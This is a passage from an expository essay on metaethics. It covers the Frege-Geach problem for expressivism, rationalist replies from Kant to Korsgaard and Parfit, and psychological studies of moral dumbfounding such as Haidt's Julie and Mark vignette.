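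In 1996, Mark van Roojen showed that this proposal makes too many arguments valid. Suppose the father's second premise is replaced with "It is bad to disapprove of tormenting the cat without also disapproving of getting your little brother to torment it." On Blackburn's account, both premises express exactly the same attitude, so the new argument should be valid if the old one was. But it isn't, because disapproving of one without the other could be bad for an unrelated reason. For example, a tyrant might kill a hundred people if anyone did so. It wouldn't follow that getting your brother to torment the cat is bad.

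Blackburn relied on the wrong kind of clash. The father in his example resembles someone who thinks that lying is wrong and lies anyway. Such a person fails to live up to his own standards, which is a fault, but he has not contradicted himself. To explain validity, an expressivist needs attitudes that clash in the way that believing it is raining clashes with believing it is not. Blackburn later changed his account so that accepting an "if" sentence means committing oneself to either rejecting its first part or accepting its second.

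### Can an expressivist call moral claims true?

Blackburn's work on "if" is part of a larger project, quasi-realism, which aims to show that people who don't believe in moral facts are still entitled to talk as though there were some. On his view, they can say that tormenting the cat would be bad even if everyone approved of it, though this sounds like something only a realist could say. He treats the claim as one more moral judgment, which expresses disapproval of tormenting cats regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Most of us have this attitude, and we can have it without believing in a special property of badness.

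Some expressivists treat the word "true" in a similar way. On deflationary theories of truth, saying "It is true that tormenting the cat is bad" adds nothing to saying "Tormenting the cat is bad". If so, anyone willing to make the second claim can make the first. Emotivists said that moral claims are neither true nor false. Expressivists who accept a deflationary theory can call some moral claims true, and deny only that they are true in a stronger sense, such as corresponding to moral facts.

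James Dreier argued in 1996 that thin truth does not solve Geach's problem, even though premises that can be true can presumably appear in valid arguments. Suppose we invent a word, "hullo-ish", and stipulate that to say "Ana is hullo-ish" is to greet Ana. We can add that saying "It is true that Ana is hullo-ish" is another way of greeting her. We still have no idea what "If Ana is hullo-ish, then Ben is hullo-ish" means. Thin truth lets us repeat sentences we already understand, but the expressivist still has to explain sentences with "if".

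Quasi-realism also makes it hard to say what distinguishes expressivists from their opponents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* calls this the problem of "saving the differences". If moral claims can be true, express propositions and be believed, all in the thin sense, the expressivist seems to agree with everything a realist says. The difference most likely lies in what it takes to accept a moral claim. Unlike accepting that stealing is common, accepting that stealing is wrong consists in having something like a con-attitude towards stealing.

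### Gibbard's worlds and norms

Allan Gibbard's norm theory of 1990 is more systematic. Norms are rules that forbid, permit or require actions. Few people have a rule for everything, so Gibbard identified a judgment by the pairs of facts and norms it rules out. Each pair combines a complete way the world might be with a complete system of norms. For example, a person who judges that an act is permissible rules out every pair in which the act is a lie and the norms forbid lying.

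The father's argument is easy to check this way if we simplify by treating "bad" as "forbidden". A pair can treat the two acts in four ways.

| Tormenting the cat | Getting your brother to do it | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Forbidden | Neither premise |
| Forbidden | Not forbidden | The second premise |
| Not forbidden | Forbidden | The first premise |
| Not forbidden | Not forbidden | The first premise |

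Someone who accepts both premises is left only with pairs in which both acts are forbidden, so they cannot consistently reject the conclusion. The boy who sees no harm in tormenting cats can still accept the second premise, because that only requires him to rule out the second row.

The pairs include facts as well as norms because moral reasoning usually mixes them. Suppose Ana accepts a norm against causing pain for fun but isn't sure whether cats feel pain. If she learns that they do, she rules out every pair in which they don't. Her norm forbids tormenting cats for fun in all the remaining pairs, so she can conclude that doing so is bad. Gibbard can also handle mixed sentences such as "Either cats feel no pain or tormenting them is bad". This sentence rules out exactly the pairs in which cats feel pain and the norms don't forbid tormenting them.

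This resembles how logicians represent ordinary beliefs, by the possibilities they exclude, and it correctly identifies which arguments are valid. Critics doubt that it explains why they are valid. A set of pairs keeps track of a state of mind, but an expressivist must also say which state of mind it is and why it should exclude the others. The difficulty is clearest with the word "not".

### Three places for "not"

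Nicholas Unwin pointed out in 1999 that we can insert "not" into "Jon thinks that murder is wrong" in three places:

- Jon does not think that murder is wrong.
- Jon thinks that murder is not wrong.
- Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong.

The first would be true if Jon had never considered the matter. The second means that he has considered it and thinks murder is permissible, and the third means that he thinks murder is obligatory. An expressivist who confused any two of these would be making a serious mistake.

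Now suppose that to think murder wrong is simply to disapprove of murder. "Jon disapproves of murder" has only two places for "not". "Jon does not disapprove of murder" matches the first sentence, and "Jon disapproves of not murdering" matches the third. Neither matches the second. So the expressivist hasn't said what it is to think that murder is not wrong, and can't explain why "murder is wrong" and "murder is not wrong" contradict each other.

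Perhaps "murder is not wrong" expresses disapproval of something else. Schroeder (2008), in *How expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation*, proves that this cannot work. Whistling makes a less distracting example than murder:

1. If "whistling is not wrong" contradicts "whistling is wrong" because the two express disapproval of incompatible things, the first must express disapproval of something incompatible with whistling. Call it X.
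2. By the same reasoning, "not whistling is not wrong" must express disapproval of something incompatible with not whistling. Call it Y.
3. Anyone who does X is not whistling, and anyone who does Y is whistling, so X and Y are incompatible.
4. Therefore, "whistling is not wrong" and "not whistling is not wrong" contradict each other.

But they don't. Both are true, since we may whistle or not as we please.

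Most expressivists have responded by introducing a second attitude, called tolerance. On this view, to think that murder is not wrong is to tolerate murder, and nobody can coherently tolerate what they disapprove of. This seems right only because we already think of tolerance as the opposite of disapproval. When two beliefs clash, they are the same attitude towards contradictory things, but disapproval and tolerance are supposed to be different attitudes towards the same thing, so the expressivist needs to explain why they clash. Schroeder compares this to saying that permissibility and impermissibility are separate, unanalyzable properties and that it just happens to be logically impossible for an act to have both, which assumes what was supposed to be explained.

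Gibbard's later theory, based on plans, has a related problem. He distinguished judgments by which imaginary, fully decided planners a person making the judgment could agree with. Because he assumed that these planners always decide either to do an act or not to do it, thinking that murder is not wrong comes out the same as thinking that not murdering is wrong. Dreier proposed to fix this by letting the planners be indifferent between two options, which is different from being undecided. Schroeder accepts that this separates the two judgments, but replies that it still takes the clash between disapproval and tolerance for granted.

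The same problem arises for "and", "or", "every" and "possibly", as well as for combinations of them. For example, Jon may think that murder is wrong and stealing is wrong, and may have further thoughts about whether that whole claim is correct. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accept that each new construction brings a new kind of attitude. On this view, even fairly simple moral sentences require thousands of kinds of attitude. Descriptive sentences, however complicated, require only belief.

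### Being for, and what it costs

Schroeder worked out a solution by asking why "grass is green" raises no such problem. To think that grass is green is to have a general attitude, belief, towards a content that includes being green, which leaves room for a "not" inside the belief. He proposed giving moral attitudes the same structure, with a general attitude he calls "being for". This is a positive attitude that tends to lead people to do whatever they are for. On this view, to disapprove of murder is to be for blaming people for murder, which gives us a third place for "not".

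| Judgment | As disapproval | As being for |
|---|---|---|
| Jon thinks that murder is wrong | Jon disapproves of murder | Jon is for blaming for murder |
| Jon does not think that murder is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of murder | Jon is not for blaming for murder |
| Jon thinks that murder is not wrong | No place for "not" | Jon is for not blaming for murder |
| Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong | Jon disapproves of not murdering | Jon is for blaming for not murdering |

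Disapproval and tolerance are now the same attitude towards contradictory things, blaming and not blaming. It doesn't matter much whether the attitude is towards blame. Schroeder says being for avoiding murder would work equally well, provided the attitude has this structure.

The conclusion of the father's argument follows from its premises. Suppose T stands for blaming people for tormenting the cat, and B for blaming them for getting their little brothers to do it. The first premise expresses being for T. If we read "if" as logicians usually do, the second premise means "either tormenting the cat is not bad or getting your brother to do it is bad", and it expresses being for either not-T or B. Someone who accepts both premises is for two things that can only be done together by doing B. Someone who rejects the conclusion is for not-B. So a father who accepts the premises and rejects the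 conclusion is for things that cannot all be done. If it is inconsistent to be for contradictory things, as it is to believe or intend them, he has contradicted himself.

Schroeder has not shown that any attitude has the properties he needs. He thinks expressivists may reasonably assume that one does, since intention seems to behave this way. Sentences that mix moral and descriptive parts raise a larger problem. "Stealing is wrong or the sky is blue" is inconsistent with the pair "stealing is not wrong" and "the sky is not blue". Expressivists can explain this as one attitude towards contradictory things only if all three sentences express the same attitude. So "the sky is blue" has to express being for something, which makes ordinary belief a non-cognitive attitude.

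*Being For* (Mabrito 2009), a review of the book in which Schroeder developed the theory, describes how this might work. Schroeder first suggests that to believe that the sky is blue is to be for proceeding as if it is blue, that is, for treating the matter as settled when deciding what to do. But the rule for "not" then wrongly implies that to believe that the sky is not blue is to be for *not* proceeding as if it is blue. A prisoner in a windowless cell might be for that because she has no idea what the sky looks like, without believing that it is not blue. Schroeder fixes this by using pairs of attitudes instead of single ones, which makes the theory much more complex.

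The theory also conflicts with one of the main arguments for non-cognitivism, the argument from motivation. That argument depends on a sharp distinction between beliefs and attitudes, which needs rethinking if beliefs are themselves a kind of the attitude of being for. Schroeder is not an expressivist. He worked out what he took to be the only adequate version of expressivism and concluded that it is probably false, partly because he could not see how to extend it to words for time and possibility.

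Others deny that it is the only adequate version. Mabrito suggests that the clash between disapproval and tolerance may be no more mysterious than the clash between contradictory beliefs. Suppose that beliefs clash because each aims at truth and they cannot both be true. Perhaps disapproving of stealing also has an aim, such as getting thieves blamed, and tolerating stealing has the aim of not bringing that about. These aims cannot both succeed either, though the attitudes are of different kinds. Sinclair (2011), in *Moral expressivism and sentential negation*, also rejects Schroeder's claim and defends two other accounts. Schroeder is right that expressivists need to explain why disapproval and tolerance clash. But he admits that nobody has satisfactorily explained why contradictory beliefs clash. His advantage is that everyone already agrees that they do, whereas the clash between disapproval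 and tolerance is in dispute.

### Hybrid views

Hybrid theorists think moral claims express both beliefs and attitudes, and they hope to avoid these difficulties that way. They often model their theories on insults. When an American Southerner complains that Molly is dating a "yankee", he expresses both a belief that her boyfriend is from the North and a low opinion of him. Such words fit easily into sentences with "if" and "not".

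Michael Ridge proposed in 2006 that a person who says tormenting the cat is bad expresses both disapproval of anything that has a certain property and a belief that tormenting the cat has it. For a utilitarian, the property might be causing more suffering than happiness. On this view, the father's second premise expresses the same general disapproval, along with a belief that if tormenting the cat has the property, getting one's brother to do it has the property too. From these two beliefs, it follows by ordinary logic that getting one's brother to torment the cat has the property.

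This handles one person's reasoning neatly but makes disagreement harder to explain. Suppose a utilitarian says that a certain lie is wrong, meaning partly that it causes more suffering than happiness. A follower of Kant says that it is not wrong, meaning partly that it shows no disrespect for anyone's autonomy. Both beliefs could be true, so the two people must disagree in their attitudes. Other hybrid theorists say that a moral word ascribes the same property whoever uses it. They can explain the disagreement more easily, but they have to say what the property is, the question that led many people to non-cognitivism.

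### Where the debate stands

A minority of philosophers still hold non-cognitivist views. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 69 percent accepted or leaned towards cognitivism about moral judgment and about 21 percent non-cognitivism. On another question, which listed more specific theories, about 11 percent favored expressivism. The survey didn't collect philosophers' reasons, so it doesn't show how many cognitivists Geach persuaded.

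Work on the problem has become more technical. *Expression and Guidance* lists five proposals published between 2014 and 2016. In one of them, Derek Baker and Jack Woods argue that different attitudes towards the same thing often clash, so expressivists may rely on such clashes after all. *The Frege-Geach Problem* (Woods 2017) surveys the main approaches, from Blackburn's early one to Schroeder's.

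Non-cognitivists have to explain "fears that", "hopes that" and "wonders whether" as well as "if" and "not". Suppose Frank fears that lying is wrong. If "lying is wrong" means what it does because it expresses disapproval of lying, Frank's fear seems to be directed at disapproval. But Frank is afraid that he has done wrong, and he may not be afraid of disapproving of anything. Schroeder thinks that non-cognitivists have made very little progress with these phrases. Cognitivists have a real advantage here because they can treat "wrong" like any other descriptive word. That advantage has to be weighed against the difficulty of saying what kind of fact moral claims describe.

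### Feelings, plans and consistency

To meet Geach's objection, later expressivists moved away from Ayer's view that moral claims express feelings. Mixed feelings are not generally inconsistent. A man can be terrified of flying to see his dying mother, and equally terrified of not going, without contradicting himself. But if he intends both to fly tonight and to stay at home tonight, he has made a mistake, much as he would have if he believed both that he would go and that he wouldn't. This is why Gibbard turned to norms and plans, and why Schroeder takes intention as his model. For a moral judgment to serve as a premise, it needs to be an attitude that can be inconsistent with others in the way intentions can. This leaves open whether such an attitude has to be felt.

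It also means that an expressivist doesn't have to choose between attitudes and reasoning. Suppose Ben regularly takes stationery from the office. He condemns stealing and accepts that if stealing is wrong, taking stationery from the office is wrong too. Ana can point out that he is committed to condemning his own behavior. She is showing him that his attitudes are inconsistent, not just trying to make him feel guilty. If he follows her argument, he will reason his way to a new attitude or give up an old one. Facts can enter the argument as well, for instance if Ben thought the company gave the stationery away.

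For expressivists, this kind of reasoning must start from attitudes a person already has. If Ben had no attitudes for or against anything, Ana could tell him every fact about the stationery and point out every logical connection, and on their view he would still not have judged that taking it was wrong. Moral rationalists think reasoning can lead to a moral judgment without such attitudes.

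## Does ethics rest on reasoning instead?

If moral rationalists are right, Ben could work out that taking office stationery is wrong even if he had no attitudes for or against anything. This is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that moral judgments are open to reasoning, meaning that we can always ask why an act is wrong, and that a person whose reasons turn out to be bad should reconsider.

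Expressivists accept the weaker claim, that reasoning has a role in ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recent non-cognitivists have cared as much about defending moral argument as about anything else. Expressivists deny the stronger claim, that reason alone supplies the content of morality. To refute them, a rationalist must defend that claim, and some well-known arguments for rationalism support only the weaker one.

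### Good reasons and bare likings

Ana needs no reason to like coffee, but if she says that Ben acted wrongly, we can ask her why, and we need not take her seriously if she has no answer. The American philosopher James Rachels relied on this difference in his textbook *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*. He proposed that moral truths are truths of reason. According to the lecture notes *Rachels, Ch. 3, Subjectivism*, he held that a moral judgment is true if better reasons support it than support the alternatives. We can't change which side has the better reasons by wanting to, so we can be mistaken about right and wrong. Rachels thought that subjectivism appeals to people because they overlook this possibility and assume that either moral facts exist in the way that planets and trees do, or ethics is nothing but feeling.

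Rachels also revived the complaint that emotivists cannot tell reasons from propaganda. Another version of *Rachels, Ch. 3, Subjectivism* gives the example of a speaker who tells a voter prejudiced against Muslims that a candidate is a Muslim, and the voter turns against the candidate. If a good reason were whatever produces the attitude the speaker wants, the candidate's religion would be a good reason. Rachels replied that a good reason must at least be true and relevant.

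An expressivist can agree with most of this. Liking coffee needs no reason, but plenty of attitudes do. If Ana resents Ben for breaking her vase and then learns that the cat broke it, she ought to stop resenting him. So the contrast Rachels noticed may be between tastes and other attitudes, and moral disapproval may be closer to resentment than to liking coffee.

Relevance is a bigger problem for Rachels's argument. The bigoted voter is wrong to think that a candidate's religion is highly relevant, but "a candidate's religion is no reason to vote against him" is itself a judgment about how to treat people, and an expressivist can make it as firmly as Rachels did. Rachels needed to show that reason settles which considerations are relevant and how much they matter in order to get from "moral judgments need good reasons" to "moral truths are truths of reason".

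### A law for every rational being

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), tries to show this. He starts with something he thinks everyone must admit. If we ought not to lie, then lying isn't merely forbidden to human beings, as though other rational beings could ignore the rule. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral law binds people unconditionally, whatever they happen to want or feel.
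2. What human beings want and feel depends on their nature and circumstances.
3. A rule that depended on these things would bind only beings who shared them.
4. Therefore, moral laws must come from reason, which all rational beings have in common.

Kant contrasts moral laws with advice about how to get what we want. A doctor needs to know which dose will cure a patient, and a poisoner needs to know which dose will kill him. Kant says the two sets of instructions have equal worth as instructions, because each serves its purpose perfectly. He calls such instructions hypothetical imperatives. They don't show whether the purpose is good, and anyone can escape them by giving up the purpose. A categorical imperative commands an act without reference to any further purpose, so a person can't escape it by saying he doesn't care.

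With this argument, Kant shows only what moral laws would have to be like if there were any, as he admits. At one point he leaves open whether duty is an "empty concept". An expressivist can also reply that Ana can disapprove of lying by anyone, including people and Martians who see nothing wrong with it. Her condemnation then applies to every rational being, whatever that being wants, even though it comes from her attitude. So even if we condemn people unconditionally, that doesn't show the condemnation comes from reason. Kant still needs to show that reason by itself forbids something.

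### The false promise

He thinks he can do this with a single test, which he states as the rule to act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle a person acts on. In Kant's best-known example, a man needs money and knows that he will never be able to repay it, but he also knows that nobody will lend him any unless he promises to. He can apply the test like this:

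1. He states his maxim: "When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, though I know I never will."
2. He imagines that the maxim is a law of nature, so that everyone who needs money does the same.
3. He sees that nobody in such a world would believe a promise to repay. Lenders would laugh at it.
4. He wants to get money by means of a promise, and he would also be willing a world in which no one can get money that way. He can't consistently will both.

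Kant's objection is that the man's false promise works only if other people don't act as he does, so he is making an exception for himself. Kant isn't predicting that one lie will cause lending to collapse. He treats the risk of getting caught as a separate question, about prudence. A false promise may ruin the man's credit, but it may also pay off handsomely, and then he has no prudential reason to avoid it.

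The man needs a desire at the start, because if he didn't want money he would have no such maxim to test. After that he needs no emotion. He doesn't have to pity the lender or feel guilty, so a man who felt nothing for other people could follow every step. Kant thinks such a man could also act on the result. He describes a person who is cold by temperament and indifferent to others' suffering, but who helps them anyway because it is his duty. Kant allows one moral feeling, respect for the law, but he regards it as an effect of recognizing the law and not as the way we learn what the law is.

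Kant discusses three other examples. In two of them, he admits that everyone could act on the maxim and claims only that nobody could will that everyone do so.

| Maxim | Could everyone act on it? | Could a person will that everyone did? | What Kant assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill myself if life promises more pain than pleasure | No | No | Self-love exists to preserve life |
| Promise to repay money when I know I won't | No | No | The borrower wants others to believe him |
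| Let my talents rust and enjoy myself | Yes | No | A rational being wants its abilities developed, since they serve all sorts of purposes |
| Never help anyone in distress | Yes | No | Everyone may need help one day |

The last example shows how much the test can depend on what people want. Kant grants that the human race could survive without charity. But a man who refuses to help others can't will such a world, because he may one day need their "love and sympathetic participation" and would have robbed himself of any hope of it. This reason wouldn't apply to a being that needed nothing from anyone. Kant can answer that every finite rational being has needs and desires happiness. That may be true, but then the duty to help comes from reason together with a fact about what such beings want.

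The result also depends on how we describe the maxim. Suppose the borrower's principle is to make a false promise only to lenders called Ana, and only on the third of August. If everyone followed it, people would still believe promises. Kant's defenders reply that the borrower must state the principle he is really acting on, and that he doesn't care about names or dates. That reply handles obvious tricks, but the test also seems to fail to rule out serious wrongs. We can imagine, without contradiction, a frightening world in which people kill their rivals whenever it benefits them, so at best the test rules out killing by appeal to what the killer wants for himself.

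According to a note in the English edition of Kant's book, the test can only disqualify particular maxims and can't establish positive duties, apart from the duty to help others. When Kant later wrote a full system of ethics, he based fifteen other duties on a different formula, which requires us to treat humanity as an end in itself. This formula forbids killing much more directly. But it also includes a claim about what matters, and sentimentalists will ask how reason established that claim.

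### Can reasons move us without a prior desire?

Even if reason could tell us what is right, Hume's argument that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire would still need an answer. Three contemporary philosophers have offered different ones.

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepts that anyone who acts on purpose wants, in some sense, to do what he does. But he argues that a want can result from recognizing a reason. Suppose Ben has just had lunch and goes to buy food because he will be hungry tomorrow. He wants to go because he sees that his future hunger gives him a reason now, not because he is hungry. Nagel thinks concern for other people can work the same way. If Ben thinks his own pain gives others a reason to stop hurting him, and he regards himself as one person among many equally real ones, he should conclude that their pain gives him a reason too.

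A Humean will say that Ben went shopping because he already had a general desire for his own future comfort, and that some people have a similar desire for the comfort of others. A second, standard objection concerns the step from one person to another. To be consistent, Ben may have to admit that Ana's pain gives her a reason to avoid it, just as his gives him one, but it doesn't follow that her pain gives *him* a reason. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard accepts this objection even though she sides with Nagel about reason.

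Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher, concedes more to Hume. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he agrees that every action needs a desire but argues that a belief can rationally produce one. On his account, to judge that stealing is wrong is roughly to believe that you would want yourself not to steal if you were fully rational, meaning that you knew all the relevant facts and had coherent desires. Someone who believes this but has no desire not to steal is failing by her own standards, and if she is rational, she will acquire the desire. So a moral judgment can be a belief and still motivate people, at least when they are rational, and an amoralist like Ben is irrational.

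Smith's account explains motivation well, but it works as a theory of moral facts only if all fully rational people would want the same things. If a fully rational Ana would want not to steal and a fully rational Ben wouldn't mind stealing, there is no single fact for them to disagree about. Smith accepts this, but he thinks we have some reason to expect rational people to converge, because moral arguments have produced agreement in the past. A sentimentalist can say that those arguments produced agreement because human beings have similar feelings to begin with.

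Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, attacks Hume's argument. She distinguishes doubt about whether reason can tell us what to do from doubt about whether it can move us to do it, and argues that the second always depends on the first. Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, sets out her reasoning before criticizing it. Suppose a man wants to be well and knows he has to take his medicine, but out of grief or rage doesn't take it. Hume has to say that the man didn't really want to be well, or that he wanted something else more. Korsgaard thinks he may simply be irrational. We can imagine a creature that works out the means to its ends and is never moved to use them, so even ordinary means-end reasoning requires a disposition to act on reasons. A consideration that leaves someone unmoved may therefore still be a reason for him, one he is failing to respond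 to.

Paul Russell replies that Korsgaard explains only why reasons fail to move people. She can cite grief or illness, but when a reason does move someone, she says only that he is rational. She compares this to belief, since nobody asks for a special mechanism to explain why a rational person believes the conclusion of a sound argument. Russell objects that acting sets a body in motion, while believing doesn't. Just as we can ask how a flame makes anything burn, and not only why a damp object failed to burn, he thinks we can ask how reasons make people act. Humeans can answer that desires move people to act.

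This is a fair demand, but Humeans face a version of it too. Ana could want coffee and believe that the café sells it, yet not be moved to go there. Humeans assume that people are disposed to put such wants and beliefs together, and it is hard to see why a Kantian can't likewise assume a disposition to act on other kinds of reasons. Korsgaard therefore seems right that motivation is not a separate obstacle. But she concludes only that if reasoning can establish what we should do, it can also motivate us. She still has to show that reasoning can establish anything beyond how to get what we want.

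### The missing premise

Suppose Ana tries to convince Ben not to kick a dog:

1. Kicking the dog would hurt it.
2. Therefore, kicking the dog would be wrong.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, such as that it is wrong to hurt animals for no good reason. Ana can defend this by saying that animals suffer much as people do, but this helps only if suffering matters. Each time she gives an argument, Ben can ask about its premises. Sentimentalists think she must eventually reach something she simply cares about. Hume similarly thought that a man explaining why he exercises must end with his hatred of pain. If they are right, Ana's reasoning can extend her concern to new cases, but it couldn't have produced the concern.

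Rationalists answer that all reasoning has to start somewhere. We can't prove that the past is a guide to the future without relying on past experience, but we don't conclude that science expresses feeling. Reasoning requires following rules as well as accepting premises. In a dialogue from 1895, Lewis Carroll imagined a tortoise that accepts two premises but won't accept the conclusion until someone adds a third premise, that the conclusion follows from the first two. Once it has the third, it asks for a fourth. The tortoise has the premises it needs but fails to follow a rule that any reasoner has to follow. Perhaps someone who sees that an act would cause agony but finds no reason against it fails in a similar way.

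The comparison is useful but limited, because a person who doesn't mind the suffering of others can still be an excellent chemist or lawyer, whereas someone who never accepted what follows from his beliefs could hardly think at all.

Gibbard (2007) begins a lecture with Haidt's claim about quick feelings. A rationalist can accept that claim as a description of how most people come by their starting points. People also jump to conclusions about probability, but there are still correct ways to calculate probabilities.

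### Valuing our humanity

Korsgaard has tried to find a starting point that no one who acts for reasons could reject. She imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. She could destroy it without anyone finding out. She strongly disapproves of the idea, but she has read Hume and believes she disapproves of injustice only because it usually does harm. This time it would do good. She asks herself whether her disapproval is any reason to leave the will alone, and she can't answer that from how strongly she feels.

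Korsgaard thinks that people are always in this position, because they can step back from any desire or feeling and ask whether to act on it. From this she argues:

1. A being that can step back from its desires needs reasons in order to act.
2. It finds reasons in some conception of who it is, such as a parent, a doctor or a citizen.
3. It needs such a conception only because it is a reflective being, which is what Korsgaard means by its humanity.
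4. Therefore, anyone who takes herself to have any reasons at all must value her own humanity.

In a later essay, *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard writes that when we treat what is good for us as worth pursuing, we express a value that we necessarily place on ourselves.

Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflective self must decide anything rather than just watch what the rest of the person does, why it must decide by general reasons, and how it finds out what those reasons are. Korsgaard's account makes the last question pressing, because she admits that acting on a principle isn't enough to make someone moral. A person could act on the principle of following the desire of the moment, or of looking after her own interests over a whole life. The principle becomes the moral law only if it covers every rational being.

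To get that far, Korsgaard has to show that other people's humanity gives us reasons, and she has already conceded that consistency alone won't do this. She argues instead that reasons, like meanings, can't be private, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no language that only one person could understand. This seems to confuse understanding someone's reason with having that reason oneself. When Ana plays chess against Ben, she understands why he should take her rook, and they can discuss it afterwards, but she has no reason to help him do it.

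### A coherent Caligula

Gibbard introduced the hardest case for rationalists in a 1999 article on Korsgaard. He imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula knows all the facts, including what torture feels like to his victims. His aims never conflict, he chooses effective means to them, and he plans ahead, so he appears to make no error of logic.

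None of the arguments so far clearly shows that Caligula has made a mistake in reasoning. Everyone could act on the maxim of tormenting others whenever possible, so Kant has to say that Caligula couldn't will such a world because he would be tormented in it too. But Caligula may value suffering so highly that he would accept this. Hare's theory has the same difficulty with people who hold to a principle however much it harms them, whom he called fanatics. Caligula can reply to Nagel that he fully appreciates how real other people are, since he would have no reason to torture them otherwise. And if he is fully rational in Smith's sense, then fully rational people don't all want the same things.

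One response is to doubt that a perfectly coherent Caligula is possible. We can describe him that way in a story without knowing whether someone with his desires could stay coherent after thinking everything through. Korsgaard would expect him to discover that he values his own humanity and has no good reason to ignore that of his victims. Smith could expect further reflection to change what he wants. These replies give some reason to doubt the example, but they don't identify a contradiction in Caligula's thinking. Until someone does, it is reasonable to suspect that there isn't one.

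As Walden describes the dispute, Korsgaard thinks that using practical reason commits us to the categorical imperative, while the American philosopher Sharon Street denies that it commits us to much of anything. Street thinks that what someone has reason to do depends on what he values. She therefore accepts that a truly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people, and that the rest of us, given what we value, would have excellent reason to stop him. Many people find it impossible to believe that Caligula would have reason to torture anyone.

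Other rationalists say that Caligula is coherent but still irrational. They think rationality requires responding correctly to reasons as well as having consistent attitudes, and that his victims' agony is a reason not to torture them, whether or not he cares. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, supported this kind of view with an example that doesn't involve morality. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, which seems crazy even if his preferences are consistent.

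Street has defended this man too. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports one of her interpretations of the example, in which his preferences change at midnight. When Tuesday arrives, he bitterly regrets having scheduled a painful operation for that day, so his earlier and later selves are in conflict. This would explain why he seems irrational without assuming that pain gives everyone a reason to avoid it. But we can also imagine that he foresees his regret and calmly discounts it. He would still seem mistaken about what matters, which is the intuition Parfit needed.

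Parfit's approach lets a rationalist condemn Caligula without finding a contradiction in his thinking, but the rationalist must give up Kant's hope of deriving morality from consistency. In this approach, reason includes the ability to recognize that suffering matters, the premise sentimentalists said reasoning couldn't supply. Expressivists can also say that Caligula ignores excellent reasons, but they think that saying so expresses their acceptance of norms that forbid what he does. Rationalists and expressivists still disagree about whether there is a fact that he has missed. If there is, a being that doesn't yet care about anyone could learn that suffering counts against an act.

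## Do people need emotion to make moral judgments?

Psychologists can investigate the dispute between rationalists and sentimentalists by changing what people feel while they make moral judgments, and by studying people whose emotions work unusually because of brain damage or psychopathy. They can't settle it by producing a person who reasons but never feels.

Emotion could matter at different times. A person might have to feel something each time she judges an act wrong, or she might need feelings only as a child, to learn what wrongness is. Similarly, people who go blind in middle age needed sight to learn what red looks like, but they can still say that tomatoes are red. She might also judge well without feeling anything, but then do nothing about it. Most experiments test only whether feelings affect a judgment while someone is making it.

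### Judging first and finding reasons later

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) begins with a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex while travelling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the sex, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which brings them closer. Most people who hear the story immediately say this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They say the siblings will get hurt, though in the story they don't. Many end up saying they can't explain why it's wrong but just know it is, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

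For decades, most psychologists had followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people about dilemmas such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Kohlberg concluded that people reason their way to a verdict. According to Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, people's inability to explain many of their strongest moral convictions was a central motive for challenging him. Haidt's alternative, the social intuitionist model, goes roughly like this:

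1. Something happens, and a person has a quick, automatic intuition about it.
2. The intuition produces a moral judgment.
3. If someone asks for reasons, she looks for some that support the judgment she has already made.
4. Her reasons and her example influence other people's intuitions.

Haidt compares the person in the third step to a lawyer building a case. He allows that people sometimes reason their way to a judgment, but he thinks this is rare. His claim is about what causes moral judgments, and he says it is not about how people ought to judge. The claim is also only partly about emotion. He counts moral emotions among the intuitions, but he calls intuition "a kind of cognition", and a quick verdict need not come with much feeling.

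The evidence for dumbfounding was thin at first. Haidt and two colleagues interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia but never published the interviews in a journal. When the interviews began, 20 percent of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK. By the end, after an interviewer had argued against every objection, 32 percent did.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the other students had a good reason, which was that they didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate parts of it from 0 to 100 for believability. The students found it easy to believe that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nothing bad would come of it (20).

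In a second study, the researchers repeated the interviews with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer gave 19 of these students the counterarguments, and none changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 seemed dumbfounded, because at some point they agreed that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 expected the siblings or their families to suffer for it. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

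In the third study, the researchers looked for people who had no reason to object. Of 53 students, 14 both accepted that the act was harmless and thought that harmless acts can't be wrong. Only four of these had condemned the siblings. In interviews, one of the four said he had only been describing the prevailing norm, one changed her verdict, and one gave up the principle that harmless acts can't be wrong. That left one student who was dumbfounded in Haidt's sense. Students who expected damage to the relationship were much more likely to disapprove, and once the researchers took this into account, students' disgust no longer predicted their verdicts.

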